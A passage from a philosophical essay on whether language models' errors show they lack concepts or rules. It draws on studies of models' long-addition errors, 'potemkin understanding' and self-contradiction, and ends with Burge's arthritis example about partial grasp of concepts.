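If auxiliary factors are so common, one might conclude that failures show nothing at all. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever come close to saying so. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they describe a "performance-existence fallacy", the mistake of treating a system's poor performance as evidence that it has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. They point out that children make things up, give irrelevant answers and walk away mid-conversation, but nobody doubts that children have thoughts and plans. Adults remember events that never happened and see patterns in random data.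 Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

These examples are a good reply to the claim that language models have no minds because they sometimes make silly mistakes, but a weaker reply to the claim that they lack a particular concept or rule. A child who gets every subtraction problem wrong obviously has a mind, but her answers are still a reason to think she can't subtract. As Cappelen and Dever state it, the "fallacy" covers any use of poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing, which is too broad. If a competent system is less likely to fail a test than an incompetent one, failing is some evidence of incompetence, though it may be weak.

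How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks a competence depends on how often a competent model would fail the same test. Suppose a model is equally likely to have the competence or lack it, and a model without it would fail 90% of the time. If a competent model would fail only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is competent from 50% to about 18%. If the test makes so many extra demands that a competent model would fail 80% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to about 47%.

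Repeated failures on the same poor test add little evidence that a model lacks a concept or rule, because one factor unrelated to that concept or rule may have caused them all. A hundred wrong answers to the same type of question show that the error is systematic, but they don't show its cause. A model may also have an ability and still perform badly, for instance if its training has discouraged good answers to certain kinds of request.

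*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November, makes few extra demands of this kind. It has 544 questions that people find easy, each meant to test a single ability. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be consistently right over repeated tries and across the variants.

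Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors are unrelated, it will give four right answers in a row about 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. A lower consistency score therefore does not show that a model's errors follow a pattern. We also can't use the scores to estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

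When Kelly and colleagues gave the five best models four tries and counted a single success as enough, the score rose to 100%. A single success shows that a model has an ability but uses it unreliably only if luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck is unlikely for the neon sign, since few guesses would give five colours in the right order. On a question with four options, however, a system that guesses at random will be right at least once in four tries about 68% of the time.

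### When an excuse is legitimate

The linguist Roni Katzir attributes any failure by a language model to a lack of competence, never to auxiliary factors such as how it was tested. Hu and Levy quote him as saying that models' behaviour "directly reflects their competence". They take his reason to be that a model's weights and the text so far determine its probabilities for the next word, so more time or resources could not help. A person who misreads a sentence can try again, but a model can also recover from an error, with a chain of thought or examples in the prompt. Its probabilities for one text also don't show what it would do with a slightly different one.

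A more serious objection is that appealing to auxiliary factors makes claims about competence unfalsifiable. Every test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure. If a model fails, someone who believes it has the ability can blame one of these other requirements, and if it fails again after an experimenter removes that one, they can blame another. The same reasoning could be used to credit a system with an ability it clearly lacks.

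Millière and Rathkopf say that a task demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability. The first condition excludes very little, because anything that makes a task harder lowers performance. We could also require that removing the factor restores success. The defender would then have to make a prediction that could turn out false, but the test would still allow bad excuses. Smith, who never carries, gets 12 + 34 right and 19 + 19 wrong. Someone could say that she has the rule for addition and that carrying is an extra demand. Removing that demand does restore success, because Smith is always right when no column reaches 10. But the excuse fails, because carrying is part of adding in columns. We therefore have to say what the rule covers before running the test.

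An experimenter who blames an obstacle should also have evidence of it besides the failure it is supposed to explain. With the shuffled alphabet, she could ask the model for the letter two places after M, without any analogy. If it often gets this wrong, she has an independent reason to blame counting. If counting is the obstacle, the model should also make more errors when the letter has to move four places than when it has to move one. The calculator's defender has no such evidence of a keyboard problem, because people can type in numbers and get the right answers.

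Finally, help given during a test must not teach the model the concept or rule being tested. Researchers could check whether Lampinen's examples do this by giving the same number of examples to a model that certainly lacks the rule, such as one trained on text in which verbs agree with their subjects only by chance. If that model also began to choose the right verbs, it would be learning agreement from the examples, and Chinchilla's success would be weak evidence that it knew the rule beforehand.

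Evidence can count against the claim that a test, rather than a missing ability, caused a model's errors. For example, too little thinking time is a poor explanation for most of the wrong answers that remain in *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of these answers came from questions about visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with questions about text and symbols. Some other obstacle may still be responsible, but anyone who claims this has to identify the obstacle and show that the models succeed without it.

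## What models get wrong when they add long numbers

An experimenter can diagnose a model's addition errors much as a teacher diagnoses a pupil's subtraction errors, by looking at where each answer goes wrong and what mistake would produce it. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-rithmetic* for six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, testing one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without the ability to run code.

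For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they made 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked each model's 10,000 answers generously, ignoring commas and accepting a reply with several numbers if any of them was right. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well newer models add.

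### Carrying and lining up

Most of the wrong answers were of two kinds. The first is the close carry error, in which the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These totals include any 1 carried into the column, and they are borderline because a column produces a carry only when it reaches 10. For example, the model might write 39 instead of 29 for 10 + 19, where the units come to 9, or 20 instead of 30 for 11 + 19, where the units come to 10.

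Smith's answer of 28 to 19 + 19 isn't a close carry error, because the units add up to 18, far from the borderline. Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit in each answer and found that borderline columns caused far more of these errors than any other kind of column. The models therefore do carry, and mostly fail where it is hardest to tell whether to carry.

The second kind is the misalignment error, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, it becomes 5,555,550 and the sum becomes 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum for a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. A match means the model added the shifted numbers correctly for at least six digits, including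 the carries.

Close carry errors and misalignment together account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also gave runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the right answer and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. Close carry errors and misalignment leave more than a third of GPT-5's errors unexplained.

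### Tokens of three digits

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left. 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, but 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, so the last token covers only two places. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to group digits in threes, varied with length in the same way. When these two models misaligned numbers, they most often shifted a number by three places, or one whole token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time, usually shifted a number by one place.

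The pattern suggests that tokens affect how a model lines numbers up, but it doesn't show how. Both numbers in each problem had the same length, so the tokenizer split them in the same way. The models that read single digits also made more misalignment errors overall, so uneven tokens can't be the main cause. A more informative test would change the tokens and keep the addition problem the same. According to Bie and colleagues, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse did this with GPT-4 in 2024. They inserted separators so that the tokenizer grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, and the model's accuracy improved.

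Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program, and its remaining errors came from not running one or from miscopying the result. Recognising an addition problem and choosing a suitable tool is evidence that the model connects "+" with addition. But because Python does the carrying, the model's success is not evidence either way about whether its weights contain a procedure for adding long numbers.

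### How small errors ruin long sums

Suppose a model has the same small probability p of getting each close carry wrong, independently of the others. It then gets all the carries right in a sum with n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Roughly one column in five is a close carry, so adding 50-digit numbers involves about ten and adding 250-digit numbers about fifty. With p = 0.02, the model gets all ten right about 82% of the time and all fifty about 36% of the time. A model could therefore handle 98% of close carries correctly and still get most 250-digit sums wrong.

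To test this idea, Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries each model got right before its first carrying error. If a model fails at each close carry with constant probability p, its first error comes after i successes with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. For p = 0.02, this falls from 2% at the first close carry to 1.5% at the fifteenth. Gemma 3 27B's errors fitted the prediction well. The other models' errors fitted it less closely, and several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

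Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy in addition falls faster with length than a constant chance of error per digit would predict. They tested four models without tools, with ten problems in each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of the sums right at about 344 digits, Claude 4 Sonnet at 244, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 79 and Grok 4 at 73. If the chance of error per digit were constant, Gemini 2.5 Pro would get about 71% right at 172 digits (half of 344), since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Instead, the models' accuracy stayed above the constant-error prediction at shorter lengths and then fell sharply.

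Hou and colleagues infer that errors at different steps affect one another. Errors within a sum could instead be independent, with each becoming more likely as the sum gets longer. Bie and colleagues compared columns within sums of similar length, while Hou and colleagues compared sums of different lengths, so both results could be right.

### Looking ahead for carries

Models write the answer from left to right, but the first digit can depend on carries that start at the right. In 147 + 255, the first digit depends on whether the tens produce a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce one only if the units do. The units add up to 12, which carries a 1 and brings the tens to 10, so the answer is 402. A model that predicts the carry from the tens digits alone might begin with 3.

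Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models look only one column ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, the model predicts no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it predicts one. If they add up to 9, its prediction is a guess. Baeumel and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Mistral and Gemma often got the first digit wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, whether a carry came through (246 + 155) or not (256 + 142), but did well on the other kinds of problem. Llama-3 processes digits in groups of three, but it also often got the thousands digit wrong in sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9.

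Baeumel and colleagues calculated that such a model would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. In their tests, Gemma scored 97% to 98% and Mistral 95% to 97%. But their calculation treats the 19 possible column totals as equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, more than add up to any other total, so a model that guesses wrong on half of those pairs should score about 95%. Gemma did better, so it was probably using some information from further to the right. The errors on the specially chosen problems are stronger evidence for a short lookahead than the match in overall accuracy.

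Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *The Shape of Addition*, a study of Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates how much all the columns to the right contribute and rounds down to get the carry. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds, and the carry is 1. Slight noise in the estimate wouldn't change the carry at 1.51, but it easily could at 0.98 or 1.02. Off-by-one errors were in fact most common when the true value was close to a whole number. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 best fitted the errors.

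The two explanations support different diagnoses. On the second, the model has a correct method, because rounding down would always give the right carry without the noise, and its errors are failures of execution. A model that looks only one column ahead has an incomplete method. Even when applied perfectly, that method does not determine whether to carry when the next column adds up to 9. The model resembles a pupil who has not learned to borrow and improvises when she gets stuck.

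An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations, guessing and noise, by choosing problems on which they predict different error rates. In 250 + 141, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 1, so they contribute 0.91 to the hundreds. A model that guesses should wrongly carry half the time, but noise of 0.05 would produce a carry only about 4% of the time. In 152 + 251, the tens add up to 10, so a model that looks one column ahead should carry correctly. But the contribution is 1.03, close enough to 1 that the same noise would lose the carry about 27% of the time. The figure of 0.05 comes from one model on harder sums, so the exact rates would vary. Bie and colleagues' category of close carry errors includes both kinds of problem, so their percentages don't favour either explanation.

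### Adding with unfamiliar symbols

Anyone who has an abstract rule for addition should be able to apply it to other symbols. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* by replacing each digit with a letter, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae". The prompt included a table for adding the letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 99.81% with ordinary digits to 7.51% with letters, and GPT-4o's from 93.39% to 9.59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before answering, dropped from 99.16% to 55.99%. Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching familiar patterns and have not learned the rule.

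The results show that the models' skill depends heavily on ordinary digits. But people who can add also rely on memorised sums such as 7 + 5 = 12, and they would be slow and make mistakes if they had to look up every pair of letters in a table. A tokenizer may also cut a string like "dcce" into uneven pieces. These difficulties don't arise in ordinary addition, and they should matter more in longer sums. In one version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B got 55% of the letter problems right with one to three digits but under 1% with 18 to 20. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had no grasp of the procedure, though the prompt may have taught it part of it.

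### Whether the same sums go wrong again

Bie and colleagues sent each problem to each model only once, so their results don't show whether the errors recur. The independent-error calculation succeeded, but that doesn't settle the question either, because errors might be scattered unpredictably across columns and problems even if a model adds a particular pair of numbers incorrectly every time.

Yan and colleagues provide some evidence. They gave seven open models the same problems ten times each to test whether the models respected the fact that A + B equals B + A. They mainly measured how often a model got one order right and the other wrong, across 50,000 pairs. When the three smallest models always chose the most likely token, they did this in all ten tries for 8.48% of pairs on average. When the models sampled tokens at random, the figure fell to about 0.1%.

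The higher figure is less impressive than it looks. If a model always chooses the most likely token, its ten tries are nearly the same calculation repeated. Some mismatches would also occur by chance. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of the sums right overall, so even if the order made no difference to its chances, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in about 14% of pairs. Yan and colleagues counted 15% under a looser standard, which required a mismatch in at least five of the ten tries.

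The mismatches that persisted under random sampling are better evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, got one order right and the other wrong in all ten tries for 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%. Chance can't plausibly explain these, so some of its errors recur and depend on which number comes first. The count doesn't show how common recurring errors are in general, because it leaves out sums that a model always gets wrong in both orders. The wrong answer could also differ from one try to the next.

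### Is the model following another rule?

No known rival rule predicts these errors as well as no-carry addition predicts Smith's 28. A model that carried whenever a column came to 9 or more would write 39 for 10 + 19, but it would make the same mistake at every column that came to 9, and it would never fail to carry at 10. The models in *AI-rithmetic* made both mistakes, and could get many borderline columns right before getting one wrong. A rule that always shifted the first number would make nearly every answer wrong. A longer rule that listed the exceptions would fit the old answers but not predict new ones.

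The close carry errors therefore don't look like misunderstandings. They occur where anyone writing the answer from left to right would have the most trouble, and the first wrong digit is off by only one. It is still unclear whether they come from noise or from a gap in the procedure, and the cause may differ between models.

Misalignment errors are harder to classify because they depend partly on how a tokenizer splits the numbers, which has no bearing on their sum. Similarly, the pupil who copies whichever numeral catches his eye makes errors that depend on the layout of the page, and he isn't following a rule. But a misaligned answer contains at least six digits of correct addition, so the model seems to be adding correctly in the wrong columns.

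Lining up the places is as much a part of column addition as carrying is, so we can't excuse these errors just by calling alignment a separate skill. A better defence is that the model can line numbers up when its tokens make the places clear. GPT-4 improved after Singh and Strouse added separators, which supports this defence and suggests that some of its errors were execution failures.

### What the philosophical accounts imply

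On the simple dispositional theory, a model means by "+" whatever function gives the answers it is disposed to give. Suppose its carrying errors vary from run to run, with a 2% chance of failing at each of fifty close carries. It gives the right answer in only 36% of runs, but the answer that results from getting just one particular carry wrong appears in only about 0.7%. The right answer is still by far the most common, so if the theory defines meaning by the most common answer, it implies that the model means addition. But if a wrong answer comes up every time, it is correct according to the theory. If any of the 1,771 mismatches for Llama 3.3 70B are of this kind, "+" would stand for a function that sometimes gives different results for A + B and B + A.

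Warren's account gives a less complete result, because it requires a stable answer in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. An answer that appears in 36% of runs doesn't meet this standard, so we would have to derive the function's value for the whole sum from the model's dispositions to carry out single steps. This works if the model adds step by step and gets each step right 98% of the time. If it guesses whenever the next column adds up to 9, it has no general disposition for that step, and the function it means has no value for sums that need that step. If the model instead estimates the contribution of all the later columns at once, it isn't clear which steps to count.

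The many-dispositions view considers more of the model's behaviour. A model that answers 302 to 147 + 255 might answer 402 to 255 + 147, explain carrying correctly and write a program that returns 402. If so, 302 is a mistake because it conflicts with most of what the model does with "+". The results with letters, however, are evidence against a full grasp of addition. Partial grasp is a reasonable description of a model that adds short numbers reliably, misses some borderline carries and depends on familiar digits, and we can use it to predict which new problems the model will probably get wrong.

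On the community view, 302 is wrong because people who use "+" answer 402. The position Kripke develops also requires that wrong answers not be too bizarre, and a dropped carry meets that requirement. The misaligned answer 5,679,006 is much more bizarre, since two six-digit numbers can't add up to 2 million or more. An answer thousands of digits too long would make any teacher wonder what the pupil was doing. The same model may therefore seem to be adding carelessly on some problems and not adding at all on others.

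### Whether falling accuracy shows that the rule is missing

The best argument that models lack the rule is that their accuracy falls as numbers get longer, although the rule stays the same. In each column we add two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which gives only 200 possible cases. Someone who can handle all of them in a ten-digit sum doesn't need to learn any more arithmetic for a hundred-digit one. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained on sums up to a certain length fail badly on longer ones, and classes this as a failure to learn the procedure itself. Hou and colleagues' results also fit the argument, since a system that simply repeated one step would have no obvious reason to become less reliable at that step as sums got longer.

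*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes a network of this kind that does better. An AI agent wrote an adding procedure directly into the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and of a smaller model. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B lost accuracy as the numbers got longer, and so did a version trained on the same practice material. The modified models from ten separate sessions got every test sum right up to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. Even a small network can therefore hold a procedure that works on numbers much longer than those the agent checked it on, though ordinary training had not produced one.

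The written procedure is also flawed, because it follows carries across only a limited number of columns. It can give a wrong answer when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9. Such runs are so rare that the test's 3,000 random sums probably contained none. A perfect score on random problems therefore doesn't show that a model adds correctly in every case, just as a subtraction test without zeros can miss a pupil's bug.

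Defenders of the models can point out that people also get worse at addition as numbers grow. Most adults can add two-digit numbers in their heads, but few could add 20-digit numbers that way, and nobody concludes that they lack the rule. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar point about multiplication. OpenAI's o1-mini got only 69.2% of problems right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones, but we agree that nine-year-olds can multiply without testing them on such problems. The post has no data on human errors, though people would almost certainly make many.

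Yan and colleagues accept that a system that follows a rule can become less accurate as numbers get longer. They object that many models' accuracy fell for numbers of four to six digits and then rose again for eight to ten, which wouldn't happen with a calculator or a tired person. But their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B barely show this pattern. The model got 99% right at three digits and 79% at nine, stayed at about 79% up to 13, and got 58% at 20.

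The comparison with mental arithmetic excuses models' errors only if the models improve when they can write out their working, as people do with pen and paper. Yan and colleagues' standard prompt already told the models to think step by step, so Qwen2.5-7B's 58% was not a score for mental arithmetic. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning at three stages in the training of Olmo-3-7B, using numbers of two, four and six digits. Only the model from the final stage improved significantly, by 6.2 percentage points on problems where it finished both answers. It often failed to finish six-digit problems. An adult who knows how to add would gain much more from writing out the working, so the excuse is weak for these small models.

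It is more convincing for the best models of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of its sums right at about 344 digits, far beyond what anyone could do in their head. It can't have memorised the answers, because only a tiny fraction of sums that long could appear in any training text. It must have some general method of adding that works for numbers that weren't in its training text, and its falling accuracy is better evidence that this method is unreliable than that the model lacks one.

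## Stating a rule correctly and applying it wrongly

A pupil who can explain how to carry in addition can probably do it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can't make the same inference about language models, which can explain most textbook concepts. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. It then seemed to recognise, when asked, that they didn't. They think no person would give this combination of answers, and they call the condition *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

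### Why short exams work for people

A concept applies to indefinitely many cases, so nobody can test a student on all of them. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, short exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake whenever she writes a haiku or is asked to define one.

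Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of "haiku" and poems that might be haikus. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation a person might have, including f\* and all human misunderstandings. A *keystone set* is a smallest set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A person who classifies every string in a keystone set correctly therefore understands the concept.

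For haikus, the definition might be a keystone on its own:

| String | Correct value | Person who thinks 5-8-5 | Model with potemkin understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The person gets the definition wrong, so we don't need to show her any poems. The model defines the term correctly but gets the poems wrong. In general, a model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone set but differs from f\* elsewhere.

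Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. They prove only that this condition is sufficient, and an exam can be valid without it. An exam works as long as every misunderstanding that models have produces a wrong answer to at least one keystone question, whether or not any person shares the misunderstanding. For example, a model that thought haikus have four lines would fail when asked to define a haiku, even though perhaps no person believes this.

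### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts to find out how often a model defines a concept correctly but applies it wrongly. The concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy), and nine from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The researchers marked the models' 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

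They then gave the model three kinds of task. In classification, the model had to label each example as an instance of the concept or not. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. In generation, the model had to produce an instance that met further constraints. In editing, it had to change something so that the concept did or didn't apply, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

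The *potemkin rate* measures how often a model failed at these tasks with concepts it had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. These numbers are not all on the same scale. Someone who guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification to give guessing a score of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the classifications wrong. They did not double the other two rates, which mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. With the doubling undone, the percentages of wrong answers were:

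| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |

The averages don't show how widely results varied between subjects. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but only 17% of those on literary techniques, and Claude 3.5 produced an acceptable example of every bias. The game theory prompts were demanding. One asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off), and sometimes also required that no number be used twice. A model could know what Pareto optimality is and lose track of the other requirements. These constraints are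 auxiliary demands in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, and they make the failures harder to interpret. Each model also tried to generate only one example per concept, so its figures for a single subject are based on about ten answers.

One published criticism is that students also pass exams by memorising definitions and stock problems, and may be unable to apply them to anything new. Other people can give good examples of a concept they can't define. If the critic is right, a correct definition was never a keystone for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, saying they might not trust a student who could define the quadratic formula until they had seen her use it. So they simulated longer tests that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed then got ten more questions right. The longer tests helped only modestly.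 But even someone who is right 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

The researchers didn't test people on these tasks, so their results don't show how much wider the gap between defining a concept and applying it is in models than in people. They respond with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. They selected these examples to make the point, so the examples show that some of the errors are strange, but not how many. Even without a human comparison, the results show that a correct definition of a concept from these models was a poor guide to whether they would apply it correctly, which mattered to anyone relying on them.

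### Where slips fit in

Mancoridis and colleagues consider two explanations for the errors. A model might have a consistent but slightly wrong understanding of a concept, or an incoherent one made up of conflicting ideas. They don't consider that it might understand the concept correctly but apply it badly.

Their formalism cannot represent such a case. An interpretation specifies which strings count as valid, and the researchers derive a model's interpretation directly from its answers, so every wrong answer becomes part of the model's interpretation of the concept. This is very close to the simple dispositional theory of meaning, under which Smith, who never carries when adding, is right to answer 28 to 19 + 19.

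The same treatment would give absurd results for people. Suppose Maria knows what a haiku is and defines the word correctly, but miscounts the syllables in one poem and wrongly accepts it. If we read her interpretation off her answers, it differs from f\* on that poem even though she passed the test. A correct definition is then not a keystone for people, and neither is any other short exam, since people can slip on almost any poem. Short exams are valid for people only if we don't count slips as part of their interpretations. We should then treat models the same way, so a wrong answer can show that a model has misinterpreted a concept only if we have reason to think it wasn't a slip.

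The failed rhyme in GPT-4o's poem looks rather like a slip. Corder, who studied the errors of language learners, thought that people usually notice and correct their slips. GPT-4o did seem to recognise that its words didn't rhyme. People also write lines that fail to rhyme, but they cross them out before showing anyone the poem. A model that answers directly can't do this, because every token it produces stays in the text. Mancoridis and colleagues find GPT-4o's recognition of its error so inhuman, but in a person it would be one of the better signs that the error was a slip. It doesn't prove that the model had the concept of rhyme all along.

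### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models judge their own examples consistently. They asked nine models, the original seven and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model each example it had written and asked whether the example was an instance of the concept. Their *incoherence* score is again double the rate of mismatches. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases.

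This is the paper's most useful result for telling the readings apart, because it doesn't depend on disputed labels or on a comparison with people. A model that always applies the same rule never contradicts itself, even if the rule is wrong. If it thinks haikus go 5-8-5, for example, it will write poems with that pattern and accept them as haikus when it sees them again. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30%, so misunderstanding alone cannot explain their answers. They must have made slips or lacked a stable rule for some of the concepts.

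It is harder to tell whether the mismatches are slips or show that a model lacks the rule. Two of the models trained to reason before answering had few mismatches, with o3-mini at 1.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 at 2%. We would expect this if many mismatches were slips, since a model that reasons first can check a draft. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't reason first, had mismatches in only 4.5% of cases.

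The test itself may also cause some of the mismatches. A model that always answered yes would contradict itself on every non-instance, or half of the cases. In game theory, Claude 3.5 contradicted itself 52% of the time, about the same as chance, although it misclassified only 21% of the economics students' examples. If about a fifth of its own examples were also wrong, and those errors were unrelated to its classification errors, we would expect mismatches in about a third of cases. Something besides its understanding of game theory probably went wrong when it judged its own games.

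A low score for self-contradiction is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that is consistently wrong scores zero and a model that chooses its own examples can stick to easy ones. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself about the biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of the Reddit posts. It may have been following a different rule, and it may also have had reasonable grounds to disagree, since informed people can differ over whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism".

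The last experiment extends self-marking to general knowledge. When a model answered a question from the MMLU benchmark correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and also produce subtly wrong answers. The same model then marked all the answers. About 31% of the marks were not the ones the researchers expected (a doubled rate of 0.62).

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that every rejected answer reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the judge's marking of it, while wrong answers that the judge accepts go uncounted. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but disagreed with this when it marked the answer. Someone who knows what third cousins are could do the same by losing count of the generations.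 Spotting a deliberately subtle error also takes careful proofreading, as well as the concept. This may be why o3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples, gave unexpected marks in 33% of cases here. The figure is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if none of the mismatches come from slips like these.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Even a genuine misunderstanding may not show that someone lacks a concept. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man who knows a good deal about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. He also tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he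 gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge thinks the patient falsely believed that he had *arthritis* in his thigh, and so had the concept of arthritis all along. He then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and dispositions, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for various other ailments, including the one in his thigh. There, the man says something true, and his word "arthritis" does not express the concept of arthritis. If Burge is right, two people can have the same dispositions but different concepts. This contradicts even the weaker form of dispositionalism, which says only that people with the same dispositions must mean the same thing.

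Critics reply that the patient has a concept of his own, which applies to the ailment in his thigh, and that he applies it correctly. This is like saying that Smith means the no-carry function. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* answers that no such concept matches the patient's understanding, because he takes that understanding to be partial. If he had thought that he decided what "arthritis" means, he would have argued with the doctor.

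Burge's patient gets the definition of arthritis wrong, whereas a model might define a haiku correctly and then misjudge poems. If ignorance of the definition doesn't deprive the patient of the concept, some wrong applications shouldn't automatically deprive the model of it. But Burge's verdict depends on the patient's many true beliefs and on his deferring to people who know better. Models can produce plenty of true statements, but a model's deference counts for little if it also abandons right answers under pressure. Burge's imaginary community, where people use the word differently, is also harder to construct for a model. The patient picked up "arthritis" casually and had never heard anything for or against applying it to a thigh. A model learns from a vast amount of its community's text, so if people used the word differently, its weights would almost certainly be different too.

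### Which errors touch the core

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke at first did not go as far as Burge. According to Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, Peacocke in 1992 distinguished possessing a concept, which requires full mastery, from meeting the weaker conditions under which we can truly report someone's beliefs using it. For us to report that a man believes something is red, he need only sincerely assert it, know at least that "red" is a colour word, and defer to other speakers about its use. Burge's patient meets conditions of this kind for "arthritis" without fully possessing the concept. Abath prefers to say that the patient knows *in part* what arthritis is, which is close to saying that he partially grasps the concept.

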